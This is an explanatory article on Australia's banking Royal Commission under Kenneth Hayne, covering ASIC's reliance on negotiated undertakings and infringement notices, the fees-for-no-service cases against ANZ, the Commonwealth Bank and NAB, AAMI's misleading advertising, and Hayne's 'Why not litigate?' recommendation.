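# Australia's Hayne Royal Commission and the failure to litigate broad conduct obligations

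## The Royal Commission, the two regulators and the duty they enforced

The Royal Commission into Misconduct in the Banking, Superannuation and Financial Services Industry was a public inquiry into the conduct of Australia's banks, insurers, financial advisers and superannuation (pension) funds. It ran from December 2017 to February 2019. A royal commission is the most powerful form of inquiry an Australian government can call. It can compel people to testify and hand over documents, but it cannot convict or fine anyone. The sole commissioner was Kenneth Hayne, a former judge of the High Court, the country's highest court. *Final Report* (Hayne, 2019) made 76 recommendations, on subjects ranging from mortgage brokers' pay to oversight of the regulators.

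The Financial Services Royal Commission's *Interim Report* (2018), which reached Parliament on 28 September 2018, included the question of how well the regulators could identify and deal with misconduct. Hayne's provisional answer, excerpted in SBS's *Key points in banking RC interim report*, was that the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) "rarely went to court to seek public denunciation of and punishment for misconduct" and that the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) never went to court.

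Both regulators already had laws to enforce. Every licensed financial firm in Australia had a legal duty to provide its services "efficiently, honestly and fairly". This is a broad conduct obligation, meaning a duty stated as a general standard, so it takes judgment to decide whether a firm has breached it. Hayne criticised the regulators for settling that question with the firms instead of taking it to court.

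### ASIC and APRA

Australia divides financial regulation between two agencies, an arrangement known as "twin peaks". According to the interim report, quoted in The Guardian (2018), APRA's central task is to prevent the failure of the financial system and of the institutions within it, while ASIC focuses on conduct. A bank that overcharges its customers is therefore a matter for ASIC, even if the bank is well capitalised. Both agencies regulate superannuation funds.

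ASIC has by far the broader remit. Hayne counted 11 pieces of legislation that it administers and noted that one, the Corporations Act, had grown by 178% since 1981. His staff needed 86 pages for an introductory overview of consumer credit law and another 114 for the law on financial advice and the sale of financial products. He considered moving part of ASIC's work to the competition regulator but decided against it, because he thought the problem was ASIC's enforcement culture, which a smaller remit would not fix.

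The "efficiently, honestly and fairly" duty belongs to ASIC. APRA's absence from the courts concerned other statutes, chiefly those on banking and superannuation.

### The duty

A firm that provides financial services generally needs a licence from ASIC, and section 912A of the Corporations Act lists the general obligations that come with it. The first and broadest, in section 912A(1)(a), is that the firm must "do all things necessary" to ensure that it provides the services its licence covers "efficiently, honestly and fairly". An article for lawyers, LSJ's *Financial services providers under pressure to act efficiently, honestly and fairly*, calls this the overarching obligation on licence holders.

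Parliament defined none of the three adverbs. Compare a rule that a company must lodge a return by 31 October: anyone can check whether the return arrived. Whether a sales call was fair is a different sort of question, and until a court has answered it on particular facts, a firm and its regulator can disagree in perfectly good faith. The duty also attaches to what a firm does to *ensure* a standard. On its face, then, a firm could breach it through poor systems, with nobody intending any harm. (Judges later gave their reading of the phrase, notably in a case about Westpac's superannuation sales calls.)

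### What ASIC can do about a breach

ASIC can suspend or cancel a firm's licence or change its conditions, and it can ban individuals from the industry. ASIC makes these administrative decisions itself, and those affected can challenge them in a review tribunal. Cancellation could close a small advice business, but it is hardly a credible threat to a bank with millions of customers, because the customers would suffer too.

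ASIC can instead accept an enforceable undertaking, a promise by the firm that a court can enforce if the firm breaks it. Under the policy that Hayne examined, ASIC would consider one only if it had reason to believe that a contravention had occurred and had already begun an investigation or surveillance. It also had to think the undertaking would be more effective than the alternatives. But the firm must consent to the undertaking and bargains over its wording. Hayne observed that firms often acknowledged only that ASIC had "concerns", and that the facts they agreed to were often not enough to establish a breach.

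Undertakings could still be expensive. For July to December 2017, ASIC (2018) recorded $40.5 million in payments to community benefit funds, a common term of these deals, against $21.7 million in civil penalties. (All sums are in Australian dollars.) Hayne objected that the payments were far below the penalty ASIC could properly have asked a court to impose, according to passages of the interim report set out in The Conversation's *Banking Royal Commission's damning report*.

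ASIC can also issue an infringement notice, a fixed penalty that a firm may pay without admitting a breach. Under the current *Corporations Act 2001*, as compiled on the Federal Register of Legislation, ASIC needs reasonable grounds to believe that the firm contravened a provision on a specified list, and it must give the notice within 12 months of the alleged contravention. The firm then has 28 days to pay. For a company that breaches a civil penalty provision, the penalty is generally 60 penalty units per contravention. Federal law sets the value of a penalty unit and raises it from time to time to keep up with inflation. A unit was worth $210 in 2017 and later $330, so 60 units come to $12,600 at the first rate and $19,800 at the second. Once the firm pays, ASIC can no longer ask a court for a penalty for the same contravention.

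Governments originally used such notices for minor criminal offences, to keep trivial matters out of the courts. Hayne recorded that ASIC gained the power in 2004 to issue them for failures to tell the stock market about price-sensitive information, and that by the time he wrote they also covered certain consumer protection and credit provisions. The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, called their use for substantive contraventions "lazy regulation" that gave the community no guidance on what conduct was forbidden. That criticism applies especially to a broad standard, because a firm that pays a notice over a contestable judgment may go on believing that it did nothing wrong, unlike a firm that pays one for being late, and other firms learn very little. Section 912A(1)(a) was not on Hayne's list of notice provisions, so the notices ASIC issued in these years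 rested on other provisions.

The remaining tools require a court order. A court can grant an injunction, which orders a firm to do something or to stop. It can also make a declaration, a formal statement that the firm broke the law. Where Parliament has designated a provision a civil penalty provision, the court can order a firm that breached it to pay a penalty to the state without a criminal conviction.

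### The enforcement pyramid

ASIC's theory of how these tools fit together was the enforcement pyramid, which the Australian scholar John Braithwaite developed with Ian Ayres. The pyramid has persuasion at its wide base and the harshest sanctions, such as loss of a licence, at its narrow top. The regulator starts with persuasion, moves to harsher measures if a firm does not respond, and returns to milder ones when it does. Most regulatory activity takes place at the base, where persuasion works because the firm believes that the regulator can and will escalate.

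ASIC defended the model in its reply to the interim report. According to a summary of the reply by the law firm MinterEllison, *Additional powers (and funding) for ASIC rather than a narrower remit* (2018), ASIC called the pyramid a sound foundation for dealing with misconduct, particularly by larger financial institutions. It quoted Braithwaite as saying that applying the most severe sanction every time would be "unaffordable, unworkable and counterproductive", especially for an agency that oversees an exceptionally large number of companies. ASIC also accepted that it needed to litigate more, and warned that this would probably require a permanent increase in resources.

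Hayne did not reject the pyramid. He took it to rest on two practical observations, that some breaches matter more than others and that regulators have limited time and money. Neither justifies going easy on a serious breach by a large firm. On his reading, the model requires the highest response in exactly those cases, "and that is what has been missing". He objected to ASIC's practice more than to the theory. The theory seems to support him, because the largest firms have little reason to respond to measures at the base of the pyramid if the regulator seldom uses the upper levels against them.

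### Proving a contravention

Civil penalty cases have features of both civil and criminal law. The court follows civil procedure, and ASIC has to prove a contravention on the balance of probabilities (that it is more likely than not) rather than beyond reasonable doubt. But because a penalty is a punishment, Australian judges are harder to satisfy when the allegation is graver, even though the standard of proof stays the same. The usual authority is *Briginshaw v Briginshaw*, a 1938 High Court decision, from which Hayne quoted the warning that a court should not reach satisfaction through "inexact proofs, indefinite testimony, or indirect inferences". Individuals who face a penalty also keep the privilege against incriminating themselves or exposing themselves to a penalty.

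To enforce a broad duty, ASIC has to prove what happened and then persuade the judge that the conduct fell short of the statutory standard. Evidence can establish what a bank's staff said on the telephone, or what its computer system did with a loan application, but it cannot by itself establish that the conduct was unfair. ASIC can therefore prove the facts and still lose the case, which gives a regulator that dislikes losing an obvious reason to settle.

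### No penalty before 13 March 2019

One fact counts in ASIC's favour. For the whole period that Hayne examined, breach of section 912A(1)(a) carried no civil penalty.

Hayne recounted that civil penalties were rare in Australian federal statutes for the first 90 years after Federation in 1901. A Senate committee recommended them in 1989 for breaches of company directors' duties. Parliament legislated for them in 1992 and added provisions on financial services in 2002. By November 2018 the Corporations Act contained 72 civil penalty provisions, but the general duty on licensed firms was still not one of them.

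If ASIC had sued a bank in 2016 for failing to act efficiently, honestly and fairly, and had won, the court could have declared that the bank broke the law and granted an injunction against further breaches. It could not have ordered the bank to pay a penalty for breaching that duty. A judge's public declaration helps other firms see what conduct is unlawful, but it is a modest result for years of litigation against a well-funded opponent.

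To get a penalty, ASIC had to plead a breach of another provision. The same facts often breach several provisions, and others did carry penalties, including the consumer protection and unconscionable conduct rules in the ASIC Act. The maximum penalties were low. The ASIC Enforcement Review Taskforce (2017), a panel the government set up to examine ASIC's powers, gave the existing maximum for a company as $1 million under the Corporations Act and $2.1 million under the consumer credit statute. Those maximums applied to each contravention, so the total penalty in a case with many contraventions could be higher.

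ASIC left some of these provisions unused. *ASIC concedes it doesn't know how to deter misconduct* (Hastie, 2018) quotes the Commission's findings on two of them. Section 12DI of the ASIC Act prohibits a firm from taking payment for a financial service that it does not intend to supply, or that there are reasonable grounds to believe it cannot supply. As of 30 May 2018, ASIC had never started proceedings under this section or asked the federal prosecutor to do so. Section 912D of the Corporations Act gave licensed firms ten days to report certain breaches to ASIC. ASIC believed that firms frequently missed this deadline, but as of April 2018 it had never brought a case over it.

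Section 12DI would not have been easy to litigate. ASIC would have had to prove what a firm intended when it took the money, or what there was reason to believe about its ability to deliver, and both are harder than showing that the customer got nothing. Deciding whether a firm missed a ten-day deadline takes far less judgment than deciding whether it acted fairly. The absence of a penalty is a good explanation for the lack of suits under section 912A(1)(a), but it cannot explain why ASIC did not enforce the deadline.

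Work on a remedy began before Hayne heard a witness. The ASIC Enforcement Review Taskforce delivered its report on 18 December 2017, four days after the Royal Commission formally started. The government had asked it to assess whether civil and criminal penalties for serious contraventions were adequate, and to recommend ways of closing any gaps so that ASIC could prevent harm more effectively. The taskforce proposed higher maximum penalties, a power for courts to strip firms of the profits of a breach, and more civil penalty provisions, including the general duties of licensed firms. The case for adding those duties rests on the limits of ASIC's existing tools. Against a large firm that breached section 912A(1)(a), ASIC could negotiate, win a declaration that carried no financial penalty, or threaten to cancel a licence that it was never going to cancel, which left it without a sanction in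 the middle of the pyramid.

In early 2019 Parliament passed an Act that rewrote the penalty rules in the Corporations Act, the ASIC Act and the consumer credit statute (Federal Register of Legislation, 2019). From 13 March 2019 a firm that breached section 912A(1)(a) could face a civil penalty. The change was not retrospective, so conduct before that date stays under the old rule however late the case comes to trial. For several years afterwards ASIC was suing over conduct for which the broad duty still carried no penalty.

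### How the maximum works now

For a company, the maximum for each contravention is the greatest of three amounts. Astris Law, an Australian law firm, sets out the formula, which in symbols is:

maximum = the greatest of 50,000*u*, 3*B*, and the lesser of 0.1*T* and 2,500,000*u*

Here *u* is the value of a penalty unit, *B* is the benefit the company gained (or the loss it avoided) through the contravention, and *T* is its annual turnover. With a unit at $330, the first amount is $16.5 million and the turnover amount is capped at $825 million.

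A firm with a turnover of $2 billion that gained $5 million from a breach would face a maximum penalty of $200 million, a tenth of its turnover, because that is more than either three times the benefit ($15 million) or the fixed amount ($16.5 million). For a bank with a turnover of $20 billion, a tenth would be $2 billion, but the cap reduces that to $825 million. The cap applies only to the turnover amount, so a company that made $400 million from a single contravention would face a maximum of $1.2 billion, three times its benefit. Parliament set the cap at two and a half times the one million penalty units that the ASIC Enforcement Review Taskforce had proposed.

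The new scale also makes ASIC's decision to settle for an infringement notice matter more. A notice costs a company 60 penalty units, while the lowest possible maximum in court is 50,000, more than 800 times as much.

But maximum penalties are a poor guide to what judges order. Each contravention attracts its own maximum, so the total can become absurdly large. In a 2025 case over failures to keep the share market informed, Noumi faced a theoretical maximum of $11.2 billion, despite having recorded assets of just over $100 million. Justice Jackman ordered it to pay $5 million, according to Lavan, another law firm.

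### Ten years of cases, counted

ASIC rarely went to court. The interim report included a count of its proceedings, though ASIC disputed the conclusions Hayne drew from it. *ASIC may just be the best deal maker in town* (Mitchell, 2018), a scathing column for a finance trade publication, quoted the figures. Between 1 January 2008 and 30 May 2018, ASIC commenced 1,102 proceedings, of which 587 were administrative, 238 criminal and 277 civil. Ten of the 1,102 were against major banks. ASIC accepted 194 enforceable undertakings over the same period.

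In a submission quoted by Hastie, ASIC replied that it had brought civil and criminal proceedings twice as often as it had accepted undertakings. The Commission's own figures support this claim and put the ratio higher, at 515 court proceedings (238 plus 277), or about 2.7 for every undertaking. ASIC added that the numbers did not reflect the full variety of its enforcement tools.

The two sides were measuring different things. More than half of the 1,102 "proceedings" were bans, licence decisions and public warnings that ASIC issued itself, without going to court. The 277 civil proceedings were also of different kinds. A table that ASIC later released, which leaves out applications for injunctions and for the winding-up of companies, lists only 49 civil *penalty* proceedings for the seven financial years from July 2011 to June 2018. The periods do not match exactly, but that is seven a year,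 compared with about 27 civil proceedings a year over a little more than ten years. Most of ASIC's civil litigation therefore seems not to have sought penalties.

The criminal figure, by contrast, is probably too low. In the second half of 2017, ASIC counted 232 people in summary prosecutions for strict liability offences, which are minor offences that need no proof of intent. The Commission's total for the decade was 238, so it almost certainly excludes these prosecutions. Including them would show much more court activity by ASIC, though not against banks. Mitchell noted that a small-business team produced 70% of ASIC's enforcement outcomes, mainly by prosecuting directors who had failed to assist liquidators.

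The ten proceedings against major banks are less than 1% of the 1,102, but that share proves little because Australia has only four major banks and a vast number of other companies. ASIC's other actions against the same banks in the same years are more telling. Hastie's figures for the major banks were ten civil proceedings, 13 enforceable undertakings and 45 infringement notices. Undertakings therefore outnumbered court cases, and notices outnumbered both together, whereas across all of ASIC's targets court cases outnumbered undertakings by more than two to one.

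ASIC's notices to the major banks over the decade totalled less than $1.3 million, an average of under $29,000 each. Mitchell compared that total with the $9.93 billion profit that one of those banks, the Commonwealth Bank, declared for a single year. In the interim report, Hayne described the notices to the major banks as "the outcome agreed with the bank", so ASIC had not simply imposed them.

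## Fees for no service and the AAI notices: what negotiation produced

"Fees for no service" was ASIC's name for financial firms charging customers for advice, often an annual review of the customer's financial plan, without providing it. In 2014 ASIC began a project on the advice businesses of six large groups: ANZ, the Commonwealth Bank, National Australia Bank (NAB), Westpac, Macquarie and AMP. In April 2015 it announced that it was investigating multiple instances of such charging, and in October 2016 it published a report. ASIC negotiated for almost three and a half years between the 2015 announcement and its first penalty suit, which it filed in September 2018.

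The compensation estimate kept growing. A draft of the October 2016 report put the total, paid and expected, at $80 million to $86 million across the firms it covered. In August 2018 ASIC's deputy chair, Peter Kell, told the Commission that the estimate had reached about $850 million and that he would not be surprised if it passed a billion. Hayne recorded that firms had by then paid customers about $260 million, less than a third of the estimate, more than three years into the investigation.

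### The ANZ and Commonwealth Bank undertakings

ASIC announced an enforceable undertaking from ANZ on 6 April 2018 and another from two Commonwealth Bank subsidiaries a week later. The Commission first took evidence on the subject a few days after that.

ANZ had sold a package called Prime Access, which included a documented annual review as a key feature. ASIC (2018) found that ANZ had failed to provide the review to more than 10,000 paying customers between 2006 and 2013. ASIC believed that the bank's planning arm had known of confirmed cases as early as 2008, although ANZ did not report the conduct until August 2013. At the Commonwealth Bank, according to ASIC (2018), two subsidiaries either did not give annual reviews to about 31,500 customers between 2007 and 2015 or could not find evidence that they had. ASIC was concerned that senior managers had known since at least mid-2012 that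 a few customers might be missing out and that the problem might be wider. The bank reported the problem to ASIC in July 2014.

Each undertaking required a community benefit payment of $3 million. Senior managers also had to attest that the firm had fixed its systems, supported by an audit or expert report. The banks had agreed separately to the refunds, which were almost complete. ANZ (2018) said it began its refunds in 2015. By the end of February 2018, it had paid $46.81 million of an estimated $46.85 million. The Commonwealth Bank subsidiaries had paid or offered about $88 million of an estimated $88.6 million, plus interest.

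Both banks acknowledged that ASIC's concerns were "reasonably held", including its concern that they had breached section 912A(1)(a). Neither admitted a breach, but ANZ apologised to the customers who did not receive their reviews and conceded that it had not met their expectations.

### NAB's three years of bargaining

NAB ran its superannuation funds through trustee companies, MLC Nominees and, from July 2016, NULIS. Starting in 2012, MLC Nominees deducted a "plan service fee" from members' accounts to pay for an adviser to their workplace plan. About 220,000 of the members who paid it had no adviser.

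In July 2015 NAB's wealth division received legal advice that it should refund such members, and that December it reported one group of them to ASIC. Its staff, who also had legal advice to the contrary, still spent part of 2016 considering whether general help, such as a telephone service, could justify keeping the money. Hayne thought this was consistent with senior employees looking for a way to retain the revenue. One of those employees, Paul Carter, did not accept that description. The division eventually concluded that the telephone service did not justify keeping the money, because members already paid for it through an administration fee.

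ASIC depended on NAB to tell it how large the problem was. By early September 2016 NAB had set aside $13 million for the group it had reported and $21.6 million for two further groups. When it reported the further groups later that month, it gave ASIC the number of members but no dollar estimate. In October ASIC sent NAB a draft of its industry report. NAB wrote in an internal paper that it would look like one bank among several if ASIC published the draft largely unchanged, but like the worst if ASIC added the new figures.

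On the morning of 24 October, the board of the company that administered the funds resolved to recommend full refunds. Andrew Hagger, the executive responsible, left the meeting to telephone ASIC, and his note of the call contains no estimate of the cost. He told the Commission that he had earlier given ASIC a rough idea of the fees per member, and that ASIC knew the number of members and could have multiplied the two. That evening ASIC asked whether NAB had an updated figure, and a NAB employee told it to use $12.4 million. ASIC published its report on 27 October, and a week later NAB gave it a presentation that put the total at $34.6 million. Someone at ASIC complained in an internal email that the company had known about the events for about 11 months, and questioned whether licence conditions were a sufficient response. In early 2017, with NULIS's consent, ASIC imposed licence conditions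 that included a review by an independent expert.

A separate dispute over fees for personal advice lasted longer, because NAB and ASIC could not agree on how to tell whether an adviser had done the work. In 2016 Deloitte checked a sample of customer files for NAB, and 54 passed and 5 failed. NAB then proposed to ask whether customers had received a "fair exchange of value", whatever their contracts had promised. ASIC rejected that. In 2017 NAB suggested counting records of contact between customers and advisers, and ASIC answered that emailing somebody a newsletter was not evidence of an annual review. In April 2018 NAB proposed an "opt-in" scheme for its longer-standing customers. In June 2018, three years after ASIC first wrote to it on the subject, NAB told ASIC that it would refund customers wherever it had no evidence of service. Hayne judged that NAB's positions appeared aimed mainly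 at minimising refunds.

Some firms probably kept charging for services they did not provide after ASIC announced its investigation. The Royal Commission concluded only that some "may have continued" to do so until it examined the matter in public. For the Commonwealth Bank, the evidence is a term of its undertaking that required it to take reasonable steps to find and refund customers who had not received reviews between July 2015 and January 2018, a period that began after ASIC's announcement. ASIC therefore settled before anyone knew how many of those customers there were.

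The evidence about NAB is stronger. Until 30 September 2018, NULIS continued to deduct the plan service fee from members who had left their employer, although their nominal advisers had no obligation to do anything for them. In December 2017 the NULIS board received a paper that described the controls for checking advice fees against the services delivered as "non-existent". In May 2018 NAB identified 4,135 accounts from which it had continued to deduct advice fees, totalling about $3 million, after learning that the member had died. Hayne observed that NAB acted only after evidence of the same conduct at other firms had provoked public criticism.

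### The penalty against MLC Nominees and NULIS

ASIC sued the two NAB trustees on 6 September 2018. ASIC's *Fees for no service* (2018) alleges that the trustees breached the "efficiently, honestly and fairly" duty by taking the plan service fee, and misled members about whether they had to pay it. Only the misleading statements could attract a penalty.

The trustees admitted the contraventions but contested the size of the penalty, as the catchwords of the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v MLC Nominees Pty Ltd* (2020) record. ASIC argued that the total could exceed $140 million, while the trustees proposed around $20 million, according to *Federal Court highlights principles determining civil penalties*, a note by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. In September 2020 Justice Yates ordered MLC Nominees to pay $49.5 million and NULIS to pay $8 million.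 The combined $57.5 million was the largest total penalty in any civil action ASIC had brought, according to ASIC's *NAB superannuation trustee companies to pay $57.5 million penalty* (2020).

The entire penalty was for false or misleading representations. The judge made only declarations about the broad duty, but he still had to identify how the trustees had fallen short of it. They had not told members who left their employer that they could turn off the fee, had not used their own power to end it, and had kept deducting it every month.

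| | ANZ | Commonwealth Bank subsidiaries | MLC Nominees and NULIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Undertaking, April 2018 | Undertaking, April 2018 | Judgment, September 2020 |
| Customers affected | More than 10,000 | About 31,500 | About 220,000 without an adviser; about 457,000 with one |
| Refunds | $46.8 million | $88.6 million (estimate, before interest) | $116.7 million (by May 2019) |
| Payment on top of refunds | $3 million | $3 million | $57.5 million |
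| That payment as a share of refunds | 6% | 3% | 49% |
| Breach admitted | No | No | Yes |

The comparison is imperfect. The trustees had far more customers and had made false statements to them, so a court would not necessarily have ordered ANZ to pay a penalty equal to half its refunds. But the two undertakings together brought in only $6 million, roughly a tenth of the trustees' penalty and less than 1% of the $850 million that ASIC expected the industry to refund.

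A little algebra helps to show why the payment on top of the refund matters. Suppose a firm takes fees *F* that it has not earned. If ASIC catches it, it returns *F* and pays a further sum *P*, and otherwise it keeps the money. With a probability *q* of getting caught, its expected gain is:

(1 − *q*)*F* − *qP*

This is positive whenever *q* is below *F*/(*F* + *P*). If the firm only has to give refunds, so that *P* is zero, overcharging is profitable unless detection is certain. Using the refunds in the table as *F*, the threshold is 94% for ANZ, 97% for the Commonwealth Bank and 67% for the NAB trustees. The calculation leaves out legal costs and damage to reputation, and nobody has shown that any bank reasoned this way. But even facing the record penalty, a firm that thought it had a one in two chance of being caught would have expected to profit from the fee.

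The admissions differed too. ANZ and the Commonwealth Bank had acknowledged ASIC's concerns, but NAB said in *Federal Court penalty plan service fees*, its statement on the day of the judgment, that the trustees had admitted misleading conduct and breaches of both Acts. NAB itself later received an $18.5 million penalty over inaccurate fee disclosure to its advice customers, according to Money Management's *NAB to pay $18.5m penalty for fee-for-no-service FDS*.

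### AAI pays and moves on

AAI is the general insurance company of the Suncorp group and sells home insurance under the AAMI brand. One of its options, Complete Replacement Cover, had no fixed sum insured. AAMI advertised that it would repair or rebuild a damaged house "no matter the cost", but AAI could choose to pay cash instead, generally based on the lowest quote it had obtained for adequate work. An insurer can sometimes get building work done more cheaply than a homeowner can, so the cash might not be enough to rebuild the house.

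After bushfires at Wye River on Christmas Day 2015, the local member of Parliament, Sarah Henderson, criticised AAMI's treatment of people who had lost their homes, and ASIC began an investigation. Handling insurance claims was not then legally a "financial service", which limited what ASIC could do about the claims, but it could more easily pursue AAMI's advertising.

In February 2017 AAI showed ASIC new advertisements. ASIC replied that parts of them resembled the ones it was already investigating, but AAI still launched the campaign in March. Gary Dransfield, Suncorp's chief executive for insurance, acknowledged to the Commission that the business imperative to grow had "trumped" any desire to ensure the marketing was not misleading.

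ASIC issued four infringement notices that November, at $10,800 each, and AAI paid all four. AAI had denied throughout the investigation that the advertisements were misleading, and Dransfield still denied it when he gave evidence in September 2018. He said AAI had paid because it felt it appropriate to meet the regulator's requirements, and that the general view in the company was "we should pay the penalty" and move on. He agreed that one could conclude AAI's balancing of commercial risk and reward had worked.

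The figures support him. According to the Royal Commission, AAI took $426 million in premiums on these policies in the year, and $43,200 is 0.01% of that. In court the maximum was $1.8 million per contravention, or $7.2 million for four, although a judge might have ordered far less, or nothing if AAI was right about the law. The company's size did not affect the penalty under the notices. RAA Insurance, which had advertised on South Australian television, also paid $43,200 for four notices, according to ASIC's *RAA Insurance pays $43,200 in penalties for misleading car insurance advertising* (2018).

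ASIC's *AAMI pays $43,200 for misleading advertising* (2017) reports that, besides the payment, ASIC obtained a change to the advertising, a promise of clearer disclosure documents and the settlement of all remaining Wye River claims. It also credits AAMI with amending its advertising after ASIC raised concerns, which is generous because the notices covered statements that stayed on the website until July 2017, about five months after ASIC's warning about the new campaign. Because AAI paid, no court decided whether the advertisements broke the law. AAI's argument was that the policy document disclosed the cash option and that "no matter the cost" could mean only that the policy had no cap. Hayne was not persuaded and thought that AAI might have contravened the ASIC Act.

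AAI had already paid two notices in 2015, totalling $20,400, over advertisements for AAMI car insurance (ASIC, *AAMI Pays $20,400 penalty for misleading car insurance advertising*, 2015). Those advertisements were for a different product, but AAI evidently did not become cautious enough to hold back a later campaign that ASIC had queried.

### The case for ASIC's choices

Negotiation can get customers their money sooner, as seems to have happened at ANZ, which began paying refunds in 2015 and had almost finished before it signed the undertaking. The suit against the NAB trustees took two years to reach judgment even with admissions, but the trustees' members did not have to wait for the judgment. NULIS had refunded $116.7 million by the end of May 2019, more than a year before the penalty. The slow refunds were the ones NAB and ASIC were still negotiating. Some of that delay is to ASIC's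 credit, since it could have ended the argument at any time by accepting NAB's weaker terms.

The undertakings also gave ASIC a way to check the banks' systems, which a penalty alone would not have done. In June 2019 ASIC said it was satisfied with ANZ's audited attestation and an independent report by EY, with only some refunds outstanding, according to ifa's *ANZ falls in line with enforceable undertaking* (2019). This benefit does not explain why the accompanying payment was $3 million, or why ASIC did not also seek a penalty.

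ASIC was understaffed and could hardly have sued six financial groups at once. But negotiation also takes staff, and ASIC's people spent three years reading and rejecting NAB's proposals. Even the AAI notices, supposedly the quick option, came a year after Henderson's complaint. Scarce resources are a better argument for bringing one well-chosen case early than for bringing none. The plan service fee was a good candidate by November 2016, when ASIC had NAB's breach reports and its figures for a fee charged to people without an adviser. ASIC sued 22 months later, about three weeks after Kell gave evidence to the Commission. The publicity may not fully explain the decision to sue, because ASIC had sent NAB a paper entitled *Outline of Suspected Offending* in October 2017, before the Commission existed.

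The uncertainty of the law is probably ASIC's best defence for negotiating, at least with ANZ and the Commonwealth Bank. The broad duty carried no penalty, and the evidence consisted partly of missing records, which do not prove that no adviser gave a review. The NAB trustees were an easier target because they had misstated members' obligations in writing. It is unclear whether ASIC could have built a similar case against the other two banks. It could at least have asked a court to declare whether a firm that charges for an annual review must be able to show that it gave one. Neither undertaking answered that question, and when ASIC accepted them in April 2018, it was still arguing with NAB about what counted as evidence of service.

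## "Why not litigate?": Hayne's argument, its critics and its withdrawal in 2021

Hayne attributed outcomes like these to the way ASIC began its cases. When ASIC learned of misconduct, he wrote, it seemed to start by asking "How can this be resolved by agreement?" In the final report, he explained why it should start with "Why not litigate?" instead. ASIC had already adopted that question in October 2018, but it dropped the phrase less than three years later.

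### The argument for starting with the courts

Parliament, not ASIC, decides what financial firms must not do and what should happen to a firm that does it. If ASIC has a good case against a bank but accepts a promise of better behaviour, it replaces the consequence Parliament chose with one the bank was willing to accept.

Hayne argued that ASIC needs a public reason to give up a case, because it exercises public power for public purposes. Most people with a legal claim settle it because lawsuits are slow, expensive and uncertain, and they are free to do so. A builder whose client owes him $50,000 can take $30,000 to avoid a trial, or drop the matter because he is tired of it, and nobody can complain, because the claim is his. ASIC's claim against a bank does not belong to ASIC in that way. Hayne accepted that there can be public reasons to give up a case, as prosecutors have always recognised.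 But time, cost and risk are not enough by themselves, because they are present in every lawsuit and ASIC would never sue anyone if they were.

Firms also watch what happens to other firms. Hayne held that adequate deterrence depends on "visible public denunciation and punishment", and that a regulator that only negotiates gives the impression that compliance is voluntary. He drew on regulation scholar Malcolm Sparrow's warning that an agency with an unconditional preference for negotiated compliance is open to capture, meaning it comes to serve the firms it oversees. Hayne wrote that financial firms are not ASIC's "clients". Refunds are not an adequate deterrent, because a firm may gain more from a breach than it later pays to put it right.

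A settlement also leaves ASIC, the firm and its competitors unsure whether the conduct was wrongful, because no court has ruled on it. This uncertainty matters most for a broad standard such as fairness. Monash Lens' *Banking royal commission* (2019) likewise linked ASIC's preference for settlement to the untested boundaries of the law. The uncertainty also affects negotiations. Hayne thought the long negotiations over fees for no service showed that firms would not accept that they had done wrong, and that a court ruling against them would have made this attitude harder to maintain.

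Hayne's points about ASIC's public role are matters of principle, but his claim about deterrence is empirical, and he had little evidence for it. He relied mainly on the history of fees for no service, which shows that years of negotiation failed to stop the conduct at some firms, but not that a lawsuit in 2015 would have stopped it. NAB, at least, changed course after the Royal Commission's hearings, which exposed firms publicly but did not punish them. One could conclude that publicity, rather than punishment, moves a large bank, and that a regulator can also get publicity outside court.

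### How ASIC was to answer the question

Hayne wanted ASIC to have to justify staying out of court, though he did not want it to sue over everything. If ASIC has a reasonable prospect of proving a breach, he wrote, it should start from the position that a court should determine the consequences. It should then keep every form of enforcement under consideration until it is plain that the public interest requires no litigation.

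Before filing, ASIC has to know what conduct it alleges and which law that conduct broke and how, and it has to be able to prove the critical facts. Hayne suspected that ASIC had paid too little attention to these basics in some past cases, and thought better preparation would remove much of the risk. His example was add-on insurance, which lenders and other firms sold alongside loans. James Shipton, then ASIC's chair, had told the Commission that the problem was industry-wide and affected many thousands of consumers. Hayne replied that ASIC could make that much material manageable by identifying the essential wrong, which was that firms had sold people insurance they could not claim on.

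Licensed firms must report significant breaches to ASIC, so if ASIC sued, the first document it tendered in court would often be the firm's own account of what it had done or might have done.

Some cases are worth bringing even though ASIC may lose. The rules for federal agencies require written legal advice that there are "reasonable grounds" for starting a civil case. Hayne read "reasonable grounds" as covering more than a good chance of winning. An agency could have reasonable grounds because the problem is systemic, or because a judgment would help clarify the law. This matters for the "efficiently, honestly and fairly" duty because someone has to bring the first cases under a broad standard before anyone can predict the result with much confidence.

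Hayne accepted that ASIC could settle before or during a lawsuit, but said it must first decide what it wanted from the negotiation, as distinct from what it thought the firm would give. He also argued that ASIC could both punish a firm and get customers their money back, because a lawsuit often prompts the firm to start paying refunds before the judge sets the penalty.

### Recommendation 6.2

Hayne condensed all this into Recommendation 6.2, which has four parts:

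- ASIC should begin by asking whether the consequences of a breach are for a court to decide.
- It should use infringement notices mainly for administrative failings. It should rarely use them for provisions that require an evaluative judgment or, administrative failings aside, against large corporations.
- In deciding whether to accept an enforceable undertaking, it should recognise the importance of deterrence and the usefulness of obtaining admissions.
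- It should separate enforcement staff, as much as possible, from other contact with the firms it regulates.

Hayne's advice on infringement notices depended on the kind of rule and the size of the firm. A fixed penalty suits a late return, but a notice over a disputed advertisement leaves the dispute undecided. The sum is also trivial to a large firm, as AAI's payment showed. Hayne noted that ASIC could report a notice as an enforcement action even though it was unlikely to deter or punish the firm. His advice ran against the direction of the law, as a bill then before the Senate extended notices to more provisions. The ASIC Enforcement Review Taskforce had also rejected the criticism that notices were unsuitable for matters of judgment. Hayne therefore addressed how ASIC used the power, which ASIC could change by itself.

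The chapter is stricter about undertakings than the recommendation is. In the chapter, Hayne said ASIC should adopt a policy of generally refusing an undertaking over a civil penalty provision unless the firm acknowledges breaching one or more specific provisions. The recommendation replaced this with "the utility in obtaining admissions", which is much easier to satisfy. Even the stricter version would not have applied to the ANZ and Commonwealth Bank undertakings so far as they concerned the broad duty, because that duty was not yet a civil penalty provision. Hayne expected undertakings to become less common anyway, because the bill would let courts strip firms of their profits from a breach, making it harder for ASIC to argue that an undertaking achieved more than a lawsuit.

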